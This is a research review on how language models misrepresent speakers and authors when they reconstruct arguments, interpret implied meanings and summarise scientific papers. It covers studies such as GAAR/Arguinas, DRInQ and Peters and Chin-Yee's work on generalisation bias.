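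The winners, Favero, Frases and colleagues (2025), also published a separate rate for invalid questions in *ELLIS Alicante at CQs-Gen 2025*. In trials with small open models, the software labelled only 2% to 5% of the questions invalid. This is much lower than the 2024 rate, but the difference may overstate the improvement because the software could not label 22% to 46% of the questions. The reference questions also favoured a low figure. Only 11% of those in the public part of the collection are invalid, compared with 26% in the part held back for the competition, so a new question was much less likely to match an invalid one. As in the benchmark, "invalid" covers all five reasons.

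*ArgBench* (2026) applies 46 existing tests of skill with arguments to five families of models. Scores generally rose with model size, especially for finding the parts of an argument, assessing perspectives and reasoning. This is a reason to expect fewer misattributions from current models than from Llama-2, but a general score cannot replace a count like the one from 2024.

### Writing out the whole argument

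A model that reconstructs an argument has to write out every premise, including the unstated ones, so it has more chances to invent something. Ryu, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *Argument Reconstruction as Supervision for Critical Thinking in LLMs*, built GAAR, a system that reconstructs arguments and checks the results. They used it to produce Arguinas, a collection of 3,175 arguments with their reconstructions. People wrote 43% of the arguments and language models wrote the rest. The average reconstruction has eight premises, about 41% of which are unstated in the original, so GAAR typically adds about three premises.

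GAAR improves on an earlier system, AAR, which reconstructs arguments in reviews of AI research papers. AAR treats every argument as deductive, and when Ryu and colleagues tried it on politics and law, it often turned arguments from evidence into claims of strict proof. AAR also checked its output by asking only whether the reconstruction was faithful, which often missed overgeneralised premises. In the paper's example, "This medicine reduces cold symptoms" becomes "All medicines reduce cold symptoms."

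GAAR works in six steps:

1. A language model looks for fallacies, because an argument that contains a logical mistake should still contain it after reconstruction.
2. The model writes out the premises and conclusion, with the help of descriptions of common types of argument.
3. It translates them into logical formulas.
4. A logic program called a SAT solver tests whether the premises entail the conclusion. If they don't, the model tries again. If they do, the solver deletes any premise that the proof does not use.
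5. The model translates the formulas back into ordinary sentences, which makes their exact meaning easier to see.
6. A model acting as judge compares these sentences with the original text. It asks whether they are accurate, whether they include every essential premise and whether they leave out unnecessary ones. If they fail on any count, the judge's comments go back to step 2.

The paper follows one short passage through these steps. The passage argues that we allow contraception, that abortion is in effect no different because it too prevents the development of a potential human being, and that we should therefore allow abortion. In the first attempt, P(x) means that x prevents the development of a potential human being, M(x) that x has the morally relevant property, and L(x) that we allow x, or should allow it. The model added two unstated premises:

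∀x [P(x) → M(x)]

∀x ∀y [(M(x) ∧ M(y) ∧ L(x)) → L(y)]

The first says that anything that prevents the development of a potential human being has the morally relevant property. The second says that if any two things have this property and we allow one of them, we should allow the other. The solver confirmed that the argument was now valid, but the judge rejected it as overgeneralised, because the premises would also apply to abstinence and celibacy. On the second attempt the model wrote premises about contraception (C) and abortion (A) alone:

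(P(C) ∧ P(A)) → R(C, A)

(R(C, A) ∧ L(C)) → S(A)

Here R(C, A) means that the two are relevantly similar in preventing the development of a potential human being, and S(A) means that we should allow abortion. The judge accepted this version, which comes close to the bare conditional, the weakest premise that would suffice. GAAR's instructions encourage weak premises by telling the judge to reject a rule about everyone with a certain property if the writer meant only to draw a conclusion about one person. This protects well against misattribution.

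The accepted version also omits the passage's claim that the analogy is even closer for the morning-after pill. The first attempt included a premise about the pill, but the solver deleted it because the proof did not need it. The judge called both versions complete. That is reasonable if the aim is to test the logic, but a paraphrase that omits one of the speaker's points makes the case look weaker than it was.

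Reconstructions can also drop hedges. One of the published examples from Arguinas is a newspaper column against salt shakers in restaurants. The columnist questions how anyone can accurately determine which deaths are due to salt, and in the reconstruction this becomes "Deaths cannot be accurately attributed to salt consumption." The columnist also writes that if the statistics are accurate, the great majority of people who eat too much salt do not die from it. The reconstruction includes this claim without the condition that the statistics are accurate.

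### How faithful the reconstructions are

Ryu and colleagues showed Claude Sonnet 4.5 two reconstructions of the same argument and asked which was more faithful to the original. They told the model not to reward a version for repairing the original's logic. A human expert who checked a sample of these decisions agreed with 89% of them.

Leaving out ties, AAR's reconstructions won only 21% of their comparisons with GAAR's. Without any check on faithfulness, GAAR won 25% against the full system, and with one broad check in place of the three specific ones it won 38%, so the checks evidently matter. However, GPT-5.2 at its highest reasoning setting won 49% against GAAR with a single prompt and no checks. GAAR's clear advantage over GPT-5.2 was in validity, as all of its reconstructions were valid, compared with 81% of GPT-5.2's.

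The researchers also ran GAAR with 13 configurations of seven models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. A knockout tournament reduced these to five finalists, which then all played each other. The ratings work like those in chess, so a lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of the time.

| Finalist | Faithfulness rating | Cost relative to the cheapest |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, highest reasoning setting | 1131 | 8.9 |
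| GPT-5.1, high reasoning | 1003 | 3.9 |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 998 | 5.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, no extended reasoning | 976 | 2.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, high reasoning | 897 | 1.0 |

More reasoning made a large difference to GPT-5, whose high setting beat its minimal setting in 93% of comparisons. It made no difference to Claude Sonnet 4.5 or Gemini 3 Pro. The judge was again Claude Sonnet 4.5, which might have favoured its own work, but it ranked itself fourth. The researchers still chose it to produce Arguinas because it offered the best compromise between quality and cost. Newer models have since replaced all seven.

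These figures are all relative. A reconstruction with one invented premise can win against a reconstruction with two, and two tied reconstructions may both be wrong. The paper does not report what share of the reconstructions attribute to the writer a view the writer did not hold, so its results are not comparable with the 2024 figures of 11% and 15%.

The results show that a model can produce valid reconstructions more often but represent the writers less faithfully. After the researchers trained the small model Qwen3-8B on Arguinas, 95% of its reconstructions were valid, compared with 26% for the ordinary version. But the judge found the ordinary version's reconstructions more faithful in 64% of the comparisons that were not ties. The trained model had learned to produce complete arguments, and it seems to have done so partly by departing from what the writers said.

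### Supplying only the missing premise

Two studies from 2026 gave the model DeepSeek v3.2 a premise and a claim and asked only for the steps between them. *Making Implicit Premises Explicit in Logical Understanding of Enthymemes* uses two existing collections, ARCT and ANLI. Each ARCT item is a short argument with two candidate premises, one of which the collection marks as correct. Each ANLI item is the beginning and end of a little story. One begins by saying that Jane teaches piano and ends with her spending the morning drinking coffee and reading. The correct link is that none of her students had a lesson that day.

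Software translated the sentences into logic, treated phrases with similar meanings as the same, and tested whether the claim followed. This table shows how often it found that the claim did follow, in 250 cases from each collection where it should:

| Added premise | Stories (ANLI) | Arguments (ARCT) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 28% |
| The collection's own | 52% | 29% |
| One step from the model | 62% | 48% |
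| Two steps from the model | 66% | 50% |
| Three steps from the model | 72% | 56% |

DeepSeek's premises scored much better than those supplied with the collections, but this does not mean that they were closer to what the writers had in mind. The software classified half of the stories as needing no link, which is far too many, and the premises marked as correct barely changed its results. The scores seem to depend largely on whether the added wording resembles the claim, and a longer chain has more chances to resemble it.

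The answers marked correct in these collections do not reliably show what the writers were thinking either. ARCT, for example, marks as correct the unsupported premise that comment sections are a welcome distraction from work. Ryu and colleagues found that a trained Qwen3-8B picks the marked answer in ARCT about 92% of the time. That is a high score, but the model was choosing between two candidates, and a model that paraphrases a speech has none to choose from.

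When asked, DeepSeek also wrote chains of steps that led from the same premise to a neutral or contradictory claim. Evidently the model can write plausible reasoning from one premise to different conclusions. A convincing account from a model of how someone reasoned is therefore little evidence that the person reasoned that way.

In the second study, Feng and Hunter used 420 pairs of statements from the Microtext corpus, a collection of 112 short argumentative texts. One statement supported the other in a third of the pairs, attacked it in another third, and was unrelated to it in the rest. The software had to classify each pair, so guessing would score 33%. It scored 43% without added premises, 51% with one, 56% with a chain of four, and slightly less with five. DeepSeek was given the right answer for the supporting and attacking pairs when it wrote the premises, so the result shows that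 the software could partly recover those answers.

One argument in the corpus is that landfills are bad for handling our trash because they produce a lot of odour. DeepSeek's single missing premise was "Odor is a negative environmental impact," which stays fairly close to the text. In the longer chain, odour indicates poor decomposition, decomposition releases harmful gases, the gases pollute the air, air pollution harms health, and health hazards show inadequate waste management. This attributes claims about public health to a speaker who only mentioned odour, and a critic could attack them by pointing out that a bad smell need not mean poor decomposition. On average, the software got better results with longer chains of this kind.

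Neither study compares the generated premises with anything else the writers said or believed. *Making Implicit Premises Explicit* also states that its experiments test how the software classifies fixed candidates and do not evaluate premises that a model generates freely. A test of attribution would instead count "Odor is a negative environmental impact" as right only if the writer could fairly be held to it, and would count the health theory as wrong even if every step in it were true.

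### The pull of familiar arguments

One possible cause of such errors is that a model's training data contains many versions of a well-known argument, and the model restores the usual version when a speaker departs from it. The contraception passage says that the analogy with abortion is closer for the morning-after pill but does not say why. The first reconstruction in Ryu and colleagues' example adds a reason, that the pill is very similar to early abortion "in its mechanism and timing", which may be a small example of this. The model may have drawn the reason from other discussions of abortion, or may have inferred what "closer" could mean.

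The tests described so far were not designed to separate these explanations, and none compares familiar arguments with equally difficult unfamiliar ones. Their material includes presidential debates, *New York Times* columns and two editions of a handbook for debaters. Models were probably trained on much of it, or at least on the standard arguments it contains.

Researchers could test this directly by changing one step of a well-known argument and checking whether the model changes it back. For example, a speaker might agree that contraception and abortion are alike but conclude that we should restrict contraception. An accurate summary would present this as a case against contraception. If the model presented it as a case for allowing abortion, it would have replaced the speaker's argument with the familiar one. Researchers would also need to make similar changes to arguments that the model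 had not seen in training. If it misreported those just as often, the cause would be careless reading rather than familiarity.

One team in the 2025 competition, Nompt, tried to block some of these associations. According to Calvo Figueras and colleagues, its system identified the types of argument in a speech, removed the speaker's name, extracted the main points and wrote questions from the extracted material alone. The team wanted to prevent questions that brought in ideas associated with a named person or thing but absent from the text, or that agreed with the speaker instead of challenging the argument. The team's own manual evaluation found that the method solved both problems. But only 38% of the system's questions were useful, the lowest score of the 13 teams. Because the system combined all these changes, the result does not show how much removing the name contributed.

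## Tests of how models read what a speaker implies

A paraphrase often has to cover what a speaker implied as well as what they said, and the same words can imply different things in different situations. "Have you done your homework?" is a reproach when a stern father asks it of a daughter who is playing a video game, but closer to an apology when a teaching assistant asks it after realising they posted the wrong assignment. *DRInQ* (Arai and Ren, 2026) builds a test from such contrasts.

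Each item gives the model a question, a short description of the situation in which someone asks it, and five possible meanings, from which the model picks one. In an example from the paper, a timid house guest asks a host sitting beside an open, drafty window, "Don't you feel cold?" The options include "Please close the window", "You should put on a jacket", "That was a cruel thing to do" and the literal meaning, that the guest wants to know whether the host feels cold.

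### How the items were made

The researchers chose 30 everyday questions and had GPT-4o expand them to 300. GPT-4o then invented situations in which a speaker might use each question for some other purpose, such as scolding, offering or apologising, and wrote the comment the speaker would be implying. It could decline combinations that made no sense, such as asking "Have you done your homework?" to make a promise. The wrong options in each item are the question's ordinary meaning and comments that would fit the same question in other situations, so a model has to use the situation to find the answer.

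Arai and Ren recruited 62 people to check the items, and kept the 819 on which at least four out of five annotators chose the same comment. That comment became the correct answer, even if GPT-4o had intended a different one. From these the researchers selected 400 hard items, on which models tended to disagree with the annotators or the annotators had disagreed with GPT-4o's intended answer. Twelve models answered the hard items after seeing three worked examples:

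| Who answered | Accuracy on the 400 hard items |
|---|---|
| People (average) | 88% |
| OpenAI o3 | 67% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 65% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 64% |
| GPT-5, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 | 62% |
| GPT-4.1 | 61% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 60% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 58% |
| GPT-5 Mini, Qwen2.5 72B | 56% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 45% |

Guessing would score 20%. Requiring the model to explain its choice made little difference to most of the scores.

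The gap between people and models comes partly from how the researchers chose the items. They picked questions on which models and annotators disagreed, which lowers the models' scores. GPT-4o got 82% on the full set of 819. If the human average comes from the same annotators who set the correct answers, it could not have fallen below 80%. The paper is also inconsistent about GPT-4o. In the introduction it is the best model, with 76% on the hard items, but in the results table it has 62% and o3 is first. The table's figure is safer to use because it averages three runs and is reported with the variation between them.

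### Ill intent and over-strong conclusions

Arai and Ren describe two recurring errors. One was reading ill intent into a neutral or kind remark. In their example, a younger sibling is struggling with heavy groceries, and an older sibling confidently asks, "Do you need me to carry some of your shopping?" The annotators took this as an offer of help, but a model chose the interpretation "You clearly can't handle that by yourself", apparently because it treated the older sibling's confidence as condescension.

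The other error was drawing a stronger conclusion than the context supports. In one example, a parent who ignored a child's earlier request for louder music sheepishly asks, "Could you please turn down the volume?" The annotators chose "Please lower the volume," while a model chose "I apologize for not considering your love for music." The parent might feel regret, but might also just find the request awkward to make, so an apology is compatible with the scene but not implied by it.

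Either error could turn a fair speaker into a straw man. Suppose a member of the drug committee asks the manufacturer, "Why did you stop at 120 participants?", only because she wants to know. A model that wrongly infers ill intent might write that she accused the manufacturer of cutting corners. A critic could then refute that accusation, which she never made, by replying that the regulator had asked for 120. Or suppose a member who favoured quick approval last month asks, with some embarrassment, whether the committee could wait for the second trial. If the model writes that he "admits that last month's position was a mistake", it adds a confession, which a critic could use to argue that his judgment is unreliable.

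These examples go beyond what the researchers tested. DRInQ contains no arguments, and the model chooses among comments instead of writing its own. Arai and Ren do not report how often each error occurred. The design may also make models more likely to choose harsh answers, because comments that GPT-4o wrote for insults and scoldings can reappear as wrong options for kind remarks.

Evidence from newer models points the other way on ill intent. Wu and Shi (2026), in *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue*, used a story about a doctor who learns that a colleague is billing an insurer for services never provided. The doctor either keeps quiet or reports it to the clinic's compliance office, the authorities or a newspaper. In October 2026, Wu and Shi had Claude Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 rate the doctor's possible motives on a six-point scale, and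 compared the ratings with those of 867 people from earlier studies. When the doctor reported the fraud, all four models rated the desire to harm or humiliate others lower than people did, by 0.08 to 1.71 points, and the desire to help others higher, by 0.59 to 1.59 points.

Wu and Shi found a similar difference when they let a model answer in its own words. In an earlier study, people had explained why an insurance employee reported colleagues for misleading customers, or kept quiet about it. Between 8.5% and 16.3% of them, depending on what the employee did, mentioned a wish to harm, get back at or embarrass the colleagues. Gemma 4 12B, a small open model from Google, mentioned such a wish in at most 1% of its answers. When Wu and Shi added a sentence giving the employee a grudge, the share rose to between 55% and 93%.

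The two studies may therefore be compatible. A model could interpret a text charitably when it contains no hint of a bad motive, yet give too much weight to a hint when there is one. DRInQ's situations contain many small hints, such as the word "confidently". Neither study tested this explanation, and the two used different models and kinds of question.

A restatement can also misattribute a motive by being too charitable. If the source text only describes the report, "The doctor reported the fraud to protect patients" invents a motive just as "The doctor wanted revenge" would. The researchers could examine Gemma's internal states, and its ratings for duty and concern for others were even higher than the signals for those motives inside the model.

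### Reading too literally

Many other studies have found that models take remarks literally and miss what the speaker implied. Koo, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Large language models on Understanding Korean indirect Speech acts*, put the same Korean sentences into two situations. "It's nice outside" answers a question about the weather, but it is a suggestion when a wife says it to a husband who has been lying on the sofa all day. Most of the 12 models did significantly worse on the indirect meanings. The best, Claude 3 Opus, got 72% of all the multiple-choice questions right, below the human score.

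Newer models have a similar weakness with real conversation. In *Evaluating Communicative Belief Updates in Large Language Models*, Spinoso-Di Piano, Dankers and colleagues (2026) asked models whether claims that a speaker had implied were true. In scripted two-line exchanges, GPT-5.4 with extended reasoning recognised 81% of the implied claims, compared with 91% for people. In 50 excerpts from real telephone conversations, people recognised 78%, the best model, Llama 3.3 70B, recognised 60%, and the other leading models recognised fewer than half.

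Some of these misses would do little harm in a paraphrase. One caller says, "We're close to the golf course," implying that the family plays golf near home. A summary that leaves this out is incomplete, but it doesn't put words in the caller's mouth. It is more serious to miss that a speaker has taken an implication back. The same caller adds that the house is taking up time, which suggests that the family may not play much golf after all. A summary that still said they play golf near home would attribute to the caller a claim they had just withdrawn. The best model recognised both the implied claim and its withdrawal in 40% of the telephone excerpts, compared with 72% for people.

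Letting a model reason for longer can make it more literal. "Some of the tests failed" normally implies that not all of them did, although the sentence would still be logically true if they all had. Kou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Entertain, then Cancel*, asked models about sentences like this with different amounts of reasoning. Reasoning made 30 of 40 open models more literal about "some", "or" or both. GPT-5 inferred "not all" 21 percentage points less often at high reasoning effort than at minimal effort. When the researchers interrupted Qwen3-8B at different points in its reasoning, it accepted the implied meaning 36% of the time before it started, 52% after 128 word fragments and 1% at the end.

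Reasoning raised the same model's accuracy at interpreting indirect answers to questions by 17.5 points. With reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 also read "some" less literally when it had to answer yes or no, but slightly more literally when it had three options.

Models and people can also differ in how they read conditional promises. People usually take "If you mow the lawn, I'll give you $50" to mean that you'll get the money only if you mow the lawn. *Tracing the ongoing emergence of human-like reasoning in Large Language Models* (Morosi, Pantelidou and colleagues, 2026) compared 25 models with 313 people in four languages. Some models kept to strict logic, under which the speaker might pay even if the lawn isn't mowed, and others interpreted every kind of "if" the same way.

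With idioms, models make the opposite mistake, taking literal phrases figuratively. In *Multilingual Idioms in Sentences and Conversations Across High-, Medium-, and Low-Resource Languages*, Almheiri, Elbouardi and colleagues (2026) tested phrases that can be figurative or literal depending on context. In Chinese, Japanese and Russian, GPT-5.2 chose the right meaning 97% of the time when the phrase was figurative but only 35% when it was literal. An English equivalent would be taking "She spilled the beans" to mean that she revealed a secret when the story is about a dropped saucepan.

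### Whether the results conflict

These findings don't contradict each other, because a model can miss an implication in one task and invent one in another. DRInQ includes a telling detail about the speaker and a choice of several hidden meanings, which makes it easy to read too much into the detail. The questions about "some" and "if" depend on the meaning of a single word, and a model that checks what strictly follows will reject the implied reading. In a telephone conversation, nobody has picked out the relevant details in advance.

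A model that is bad at judging how strongly a context supports a claim could make both kinds of error, sometimes treating an implied claim as merely possible and sometimes doing the reverse. DRInQ could help test this because its answer options always include the question's ordinary, literal meaning, but Arai and Ren do not report how many of the wrong answers were that option.

A model that replies literally may still have picked up the implied meaning. *They Infer What You Meant* (2026) reports that all six models tested represented the sender's intent internally, but three did not reliably act on it when they replied.

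In a paraphrase, reading too much into a speaker's words is usually worse than reading them too literally, because it adds a claim to the speaker's position instead of leaving one out. Irony is an exception. In one test problem, Samantha says that her fiancé is an innocent person, and her father replies, "Undoubtedly, as innocent as a saint." He means that she is wrong, so a literal summary would attribute to him the opposite of his opinion.

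### Prompts based on pragmatic theory

GPT-4o got the problem about Samantha's father wrong until researchers told it to use a theory of how people understand implied meanings. Sato, Kawano and Yoshino (2025), in *Pragmatic Theories Enhance Understanding of Implied Meanings in LLMs*, gave six models 520 such problems with different instructions. Some prompts summarised Grice's account of implicature. Others summarised relevance theory, which holds that listeners look for an interpretation that repays the effort of reaching it. For comparison, the researchers also tried irrelevant theories and theories that they had made up. These are some of GPT-4o's scores:

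| Instruction | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Give only the answer | 84.2% |
| Think step by step | 87.7% |
| Follow Grice's theory, with a summary | 94.0% |
| Follow relevance theory, with a summary | 93.5% |
| Follow Grice's theory, name only | 90.2% |
| Follow a made-up theory of interpretation, name only | 90.0% |
| Follow an irrelevant theory of sentence structure, name only | 81.2% |

The summary of Grice's theory helped most with irony, where GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 69% to 92%. The summary's content seems to matter, since no made-up or irrelevant theory did better than the full summaries. But naming a made-up theory worked about as well as naming Grice, so part of the improvement may come from any hint that the words are not meant literally.

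That hint would be less useful in ordinary text. Sato and colleagues chose problems about non-literal meaning, which would have favoured a model that looked for hidden meanings everywhere. *Continuous Interpretive Steering for Scalar Diversity* (2026) warns that pushing models towards implied meanings in every case may make them find implications that people barely notice. "Warm", for example, rarely implies "not hot". Hota and Jokinen (2025), in *Implicature in Interaction*, found that people rated a model's replies higher for relevance and quality when the prompt stated the user's implied intent. These ratings do not measure how often a model invents an implication.

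Arai and Ren also tried instructions with the opposite aim. One told the model to be generous and not to attribute malice without support from the context. Another told it not to draw an implication from a detail unless the detail was clearly relevant to the question. A third told it to identify the question's plain intent, consider how the context changes it, and then choose. All three helped small models, and the third helped most. On the full set of items, GPT-5 Mini improved from 71% to 81% and GPT-5 Nano from 41% to 73%. Nano had scored 45% on the hard items alone, so its starting score of 41% is oddly low and its improvement may be overstated. The larger models improved little or not at all.

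*PragReST* (2026) combines both kinds of instruction, prompting the model to prefer the speaker's intended meaning to the surface wording but to infer no more than the context and the speaker's choice of words support. The same instruction would make sense for summarising someone's argument, although Arai and Ren's results suggest that it may make little difference in a large model.

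## Tests of summaries of a single author's text

Arai and Ren found that telling large models to read carefully made little difference. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, found that telling models to avoid inaccuracies made most of them less faithful. They asked ten models to summarise scientific papers and checked whether the conclusions in the 4,900 summaries were broader than those in the originals. Scientific papers suit this test because their authors usually specify whom they studied, for how long and with what result.

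### How the researchers coded a broader claim

The source texts were 200 abstracts and 100 full articles about clinical studies. Half of the abstracts came from medical journals such as *The Lancet*, and half from multidisciplinary journals such as *Nature* and *Science*. Four of the models were popular at the start of 2024, and the researchers added six newer ones in March 2025.

Two people read each text's statements of its results and coded the text as "generalised" if it contained at least one of the following:

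- a generic, which is a claim about a whole category without a quantity such as "many" or "75%", for example "parental warmth is protective"
- a result in the present tense, where the past tense would have tied it to the people studied
- a recommendation, such as that doctors should offer a treatment, as opposed to a description of what happened

A summary counted as overgeneralised if it contained at least one of these and the original contained none. A third person coded 100 of the texts without knowing their source, and agreement was high (kappa between 0.79 and 0.95).

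This all-or-nothing label cannot show a change in a text that already contains a generalised conclusion. Of the 100 abstracts from the multidisciplinary journals, 88 already contained one, compared with only 20 of the 100 medical abstracts, so the medical abstracts are much more informative. The table shows how many summaries of the medical abstracts contained a generalised conclusion under each of three prompts. One prompt only asked for a summary, another told the model to take a deep breath and work step by step, and the third told it not to introduce inaccuracies.

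| Text | Plain request | Step by step | No inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original abstracts | 20 | | |
| Claude 2 | 19 | not tested | not tested |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34 | 37 | 46 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 50 | 56 |
| LLaMA 2 70B | 51 | not tested | not tested |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 39 | 24 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40 | not tested | not tested |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41 | not tested | not tested |
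| DeepSeek | 46 | 68 | 87 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 75 | 80 |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 76 | 93 |

Given the plain request, LLaMA 3.3 added a generalised conclusion to 71 of the 80 medical abstracts that had none, ChatGPT-4o to 48 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 14. Each of the six newer models removed the generalised conclusions from only two to five abstracts.

Peters and Chin-Yee conclude that newer models tended to do worse. The two LLaMA models give the clearest comparison, because the researchers used both through the same kind of interface with the same settings. The count rose from 51 for the older model to 89 for the newer one. They also recommend Claude, whose summaries did not differ significantly from the abstracts. The support for that recommendation is weaker for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It scored 40, almost the same as ChatGPT-4.5, which they list among the models that overgeneralised. The two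 results fall just either side of the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, and neither meets the 2.5% threshold that the researchers had set for this analysis.

### The request for accuracy

Across the models, the instruction not to introduce inaccuracies nearly doubled the odds of a generalised conclusion. DeepSeek changed most, from 46 summaries with such conclusions to 87, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved slightly. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that mentioning inaccuracies may make them more likely, just as people told not to think of something tend to think of it, but they did not test this explanation. Lowering the "temperature", the setting that controls how random a model's output is, from 0.7 to zero reduced the odds of a generalised conclusion by 76%.

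### Comparison with summaries by people

Medical experts had already summarised the 100 clinical articles for *NEJM Journal Watch*, which is written for other experts. Their summaries were not significantly more likely than the articles to contain a generalised conclusion. The odds of a generalised conclusion were 4.85 times as high in summaries of the same articles by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek as in the experts' summaries.

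Live Science's *AI chatbots oversimplify scientific studies and gloss over critical details* reported this as "five times more likely", and the paper's own abstract says nearly the same. But comparing odds exaggerates differences between common events. In the test on abstracts, the odds of generalising were 39 times higher for LLaMA 3.3 than for the originals, but the share of generalised texts rose from 20% to 89%, or about 4.5 times.

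The experts were also unusually careful summarisers, and Peters and Chin-Yee expect press officers to overgeneralise more. Peters's own university, Utrecht, overgeneralised the study's results in *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings*, which reports that models "produce inaccurate conclusions" in up to 73% of cases. The study tested whether conclusions were broader than the original's, not whether they were false, and the 73% figure comes from one model with one prompt.

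### Which changes affect the author's commitments

In one of the medical abstracts, the authors concluded that the drug dulaglutide "was superior to placebo in improving glycaemic control through 26 weeks" among young people with type 2 diabetes. They specified two weekly doses, mentioned the participants' other treatments and added that the drug had no effect on body mass index. LLaMA 3.3 called dulaglutide "an effective and safe treatment option" for controlling blood sugar in young people with the disease. This summary omits the doses, the 26 weeks and the comparison with a placebo, and it adds a claim about safety, which the authors' conclusion did not mention. The authors could reject the model's sentence without contradicting their own, so they are not committed to it.

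Of the three changes, turning a description into a recommendation alters an author's commitments most clearly. Someone who reports that a treatment worked has not yet weighed its cost, its side effects or the alternatives. Turning a claim about certain patients into a generic usually alters them too, because it removes the limits that the author set. A change of tense often matters less by itself, since researchers normally report what happened to their participants as evidence about other people. These examples come from the paper's random selection:

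| Coded change | Abstract | Model's summary |
|---|---|---|
| Past to present | Coffee "did not result in significantly more" of a kind of irregular heartbeat than avoiding caffeine | The results suggest that coffee "does not significantly increase" it (ChatGPT-3.5) |
| Past to present | After diabetes in pregnancy, each additional healthy factor "was associated with an incrementally lower risk" of type 2 diabetes | Every additional healthy choice "significantly lowers the risk" (ChatGPT-4o) |
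| Description to recommendation | The results support "the use of the Mediterranean diet in secondary prevention" | Heart patients should consider it "a preferred dietary approach" (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) |
| Description to recommendation | A procedure for patients with a threatened limb "was safe and could be performed successfully" | It is "a safe and effective treatment option" (DeepSeek) |

Grawitch argues in *AI Overgeneralizes Science* that whether these are mistakes depends on what one thinks summaries are for. A patient who asks about coffee wants to know whether to drink it, rather than what happened to the volunteers in a study. Peters and Chin-Yee accept that broad statements can make science more accessible, but hold that someone who asks only for a summary should get the scope of the original. Peters told Live Science that generalisation can seem harmless or helpful until one notices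 that it has changed the meaning.

The objection holds for the coffee summary, which keeps the finding and introduces it with "suggest", but it holds less well for the others. In the diabetes example the coders recorded a change of tense, but the more serious change is from an association to a cause. Women who had more of the healthy factors may have differed in other ways that lowered their risk. The diet paper had already supported using the diet, so the recommendation is close to the original, but "preferred" ranks the diet above others. In the last example, "could be performed successfully" means that surgeons were able to carry out the procedure, whereas "effective" means that it helped the patients.

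DeepSeek also explicitly attributed its sentence about the procedure to the study by opening with "The study concluded that". This attribution doesn't help even a reader who wants practical advice, because the model could have reported the finding as originally stated and then offered the broader conclusion as its own. The percentages in this study therefore measure how often summaries became broader in form, not how often they misattributed claims. They include some harmless changes and miss some harmful ones.

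Some of the overstatement may start in the authors' own abstracts. In *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026), the one model tested usually interpreted a paper's main result as stronger when it read the abstract than when it read the discussion, at least in some fields. A faithful summary of an abstract could therefore still overstate what the authors concluded in the full paper.

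Models may also treat generics as more trustworthy than people do. *Generics in science communication* (Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues, 2025) compared how laypeople, scientists and models interpret sentences such as "statins reduce cardiovascular events". Peters and colleagues suggest that models may use so many generics because they overrate how credible such sentences are.

### Tests on newer models

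Newer models have replaced all ten that Peters and Chin-Yee tested, and nobody seems to have repeated their coding on models from late 2025 or 2026. The closest later study, *From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026), measures how certain a claim sounds instead of how broad it is. It had models rewrite single sentences from scientific papers and radiology reports. Another model, GPT-5.4 mini, then judged whether each rewrite or its original sounded more certain. People agreed only weakly with each other on such comparisons, but GPT-5.4 mini matched their average opinion better than a typical individual did.

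When asked to rewrite a scientific finding as *The New York Times* might report it, the largest models from three companies often changed its certainty:

| Model | Raised certainty | Lowered certainty |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 50% | 20% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 32% | 24% |
| GPT-5.4 | 15% | 31% |

GPT-5.4 made findings sound less certain twice as often as it made them sound more certain, so not every model is biased towards overstatement. News style explains part of the result but probably not all of it, because by the same measure the certainty differed in only 24% of news sentences that people had written about the findings. The researchers also had five smaller models summarise, paraphrase and simplify 500 whole abstracts. These models raised the certainty of 11% to 23% of the claims and lowered it for only 2% to 4%, although the method for comparing whole documents has been checked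 less against human judgment.

Two of these results conflict with Peters and Chin-Yee's. A temperature of zero made distortion more common, and prompts asking for faithfulness reduced it. How much they reduced it depended on the wording. In paraphrases of scientific findings, telling models to preserve the meaning and not to add unsupported content lowered the share that sounded more certain than the original only from 26.7% to 24.6%. Adding an instruction to preserve the original's certainty lowered it to 19.4% and made increases and decreases about equally common, but about 40% of the paraphrases still changed the certainty. The studies used different models and measured different things, so neither result refutes the other, but naming the feature that must stay the same seems safer than asking for accuracy in general.

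Belem and colleagues also tested whether models strengthen claims they already accept. They found no meaningful relation between a model's stated view of a finding and how it changed the finding's certainty. This is evidence against the idea that models overstate findings because they accept them, though a model could still be copying the usual wording of similar findings from its training data.

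Models released in 2026 also overstate what papers cover when they answer questions about earlier research. Zyskind (2026), in *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old*, asked six systems, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable, whether anyone had already studied certain research questions. One was whether knowing a few of a person's earlier decisions helps a model predict what that person will reveal about themselves in conversation. GPT-6 Sol answered that researchers had "substantially" studied this and cited a paper, but that paper covered other privacy settings and used much more of each person's history.

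For questions taken from 40 newly accepted conference papers, the models claimed 43 times that an earlier paper answered the question or would have but for one major difference. Independent checks found 34 of these claims wrong. When Zyskind had the models check the cited papers separately, they rejected 31 of the 34. The models could evidently recognise most of the overstatements but still made them when writing an ordinary answer. The 34 out of 43 figure is not an error rate for summaries, because the test covered answers about several papers and the 43 claims are only those that asserted a close match.

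*SciZoom* (2026) reports more favourable results. Two specialists checked 223 model-written statements about 50 papers' contributions against the papers themselves. They rated 91.7% as fully supported, the rest as partially supported and none as unsupported. The partially supported category could include overgeneralised claims.

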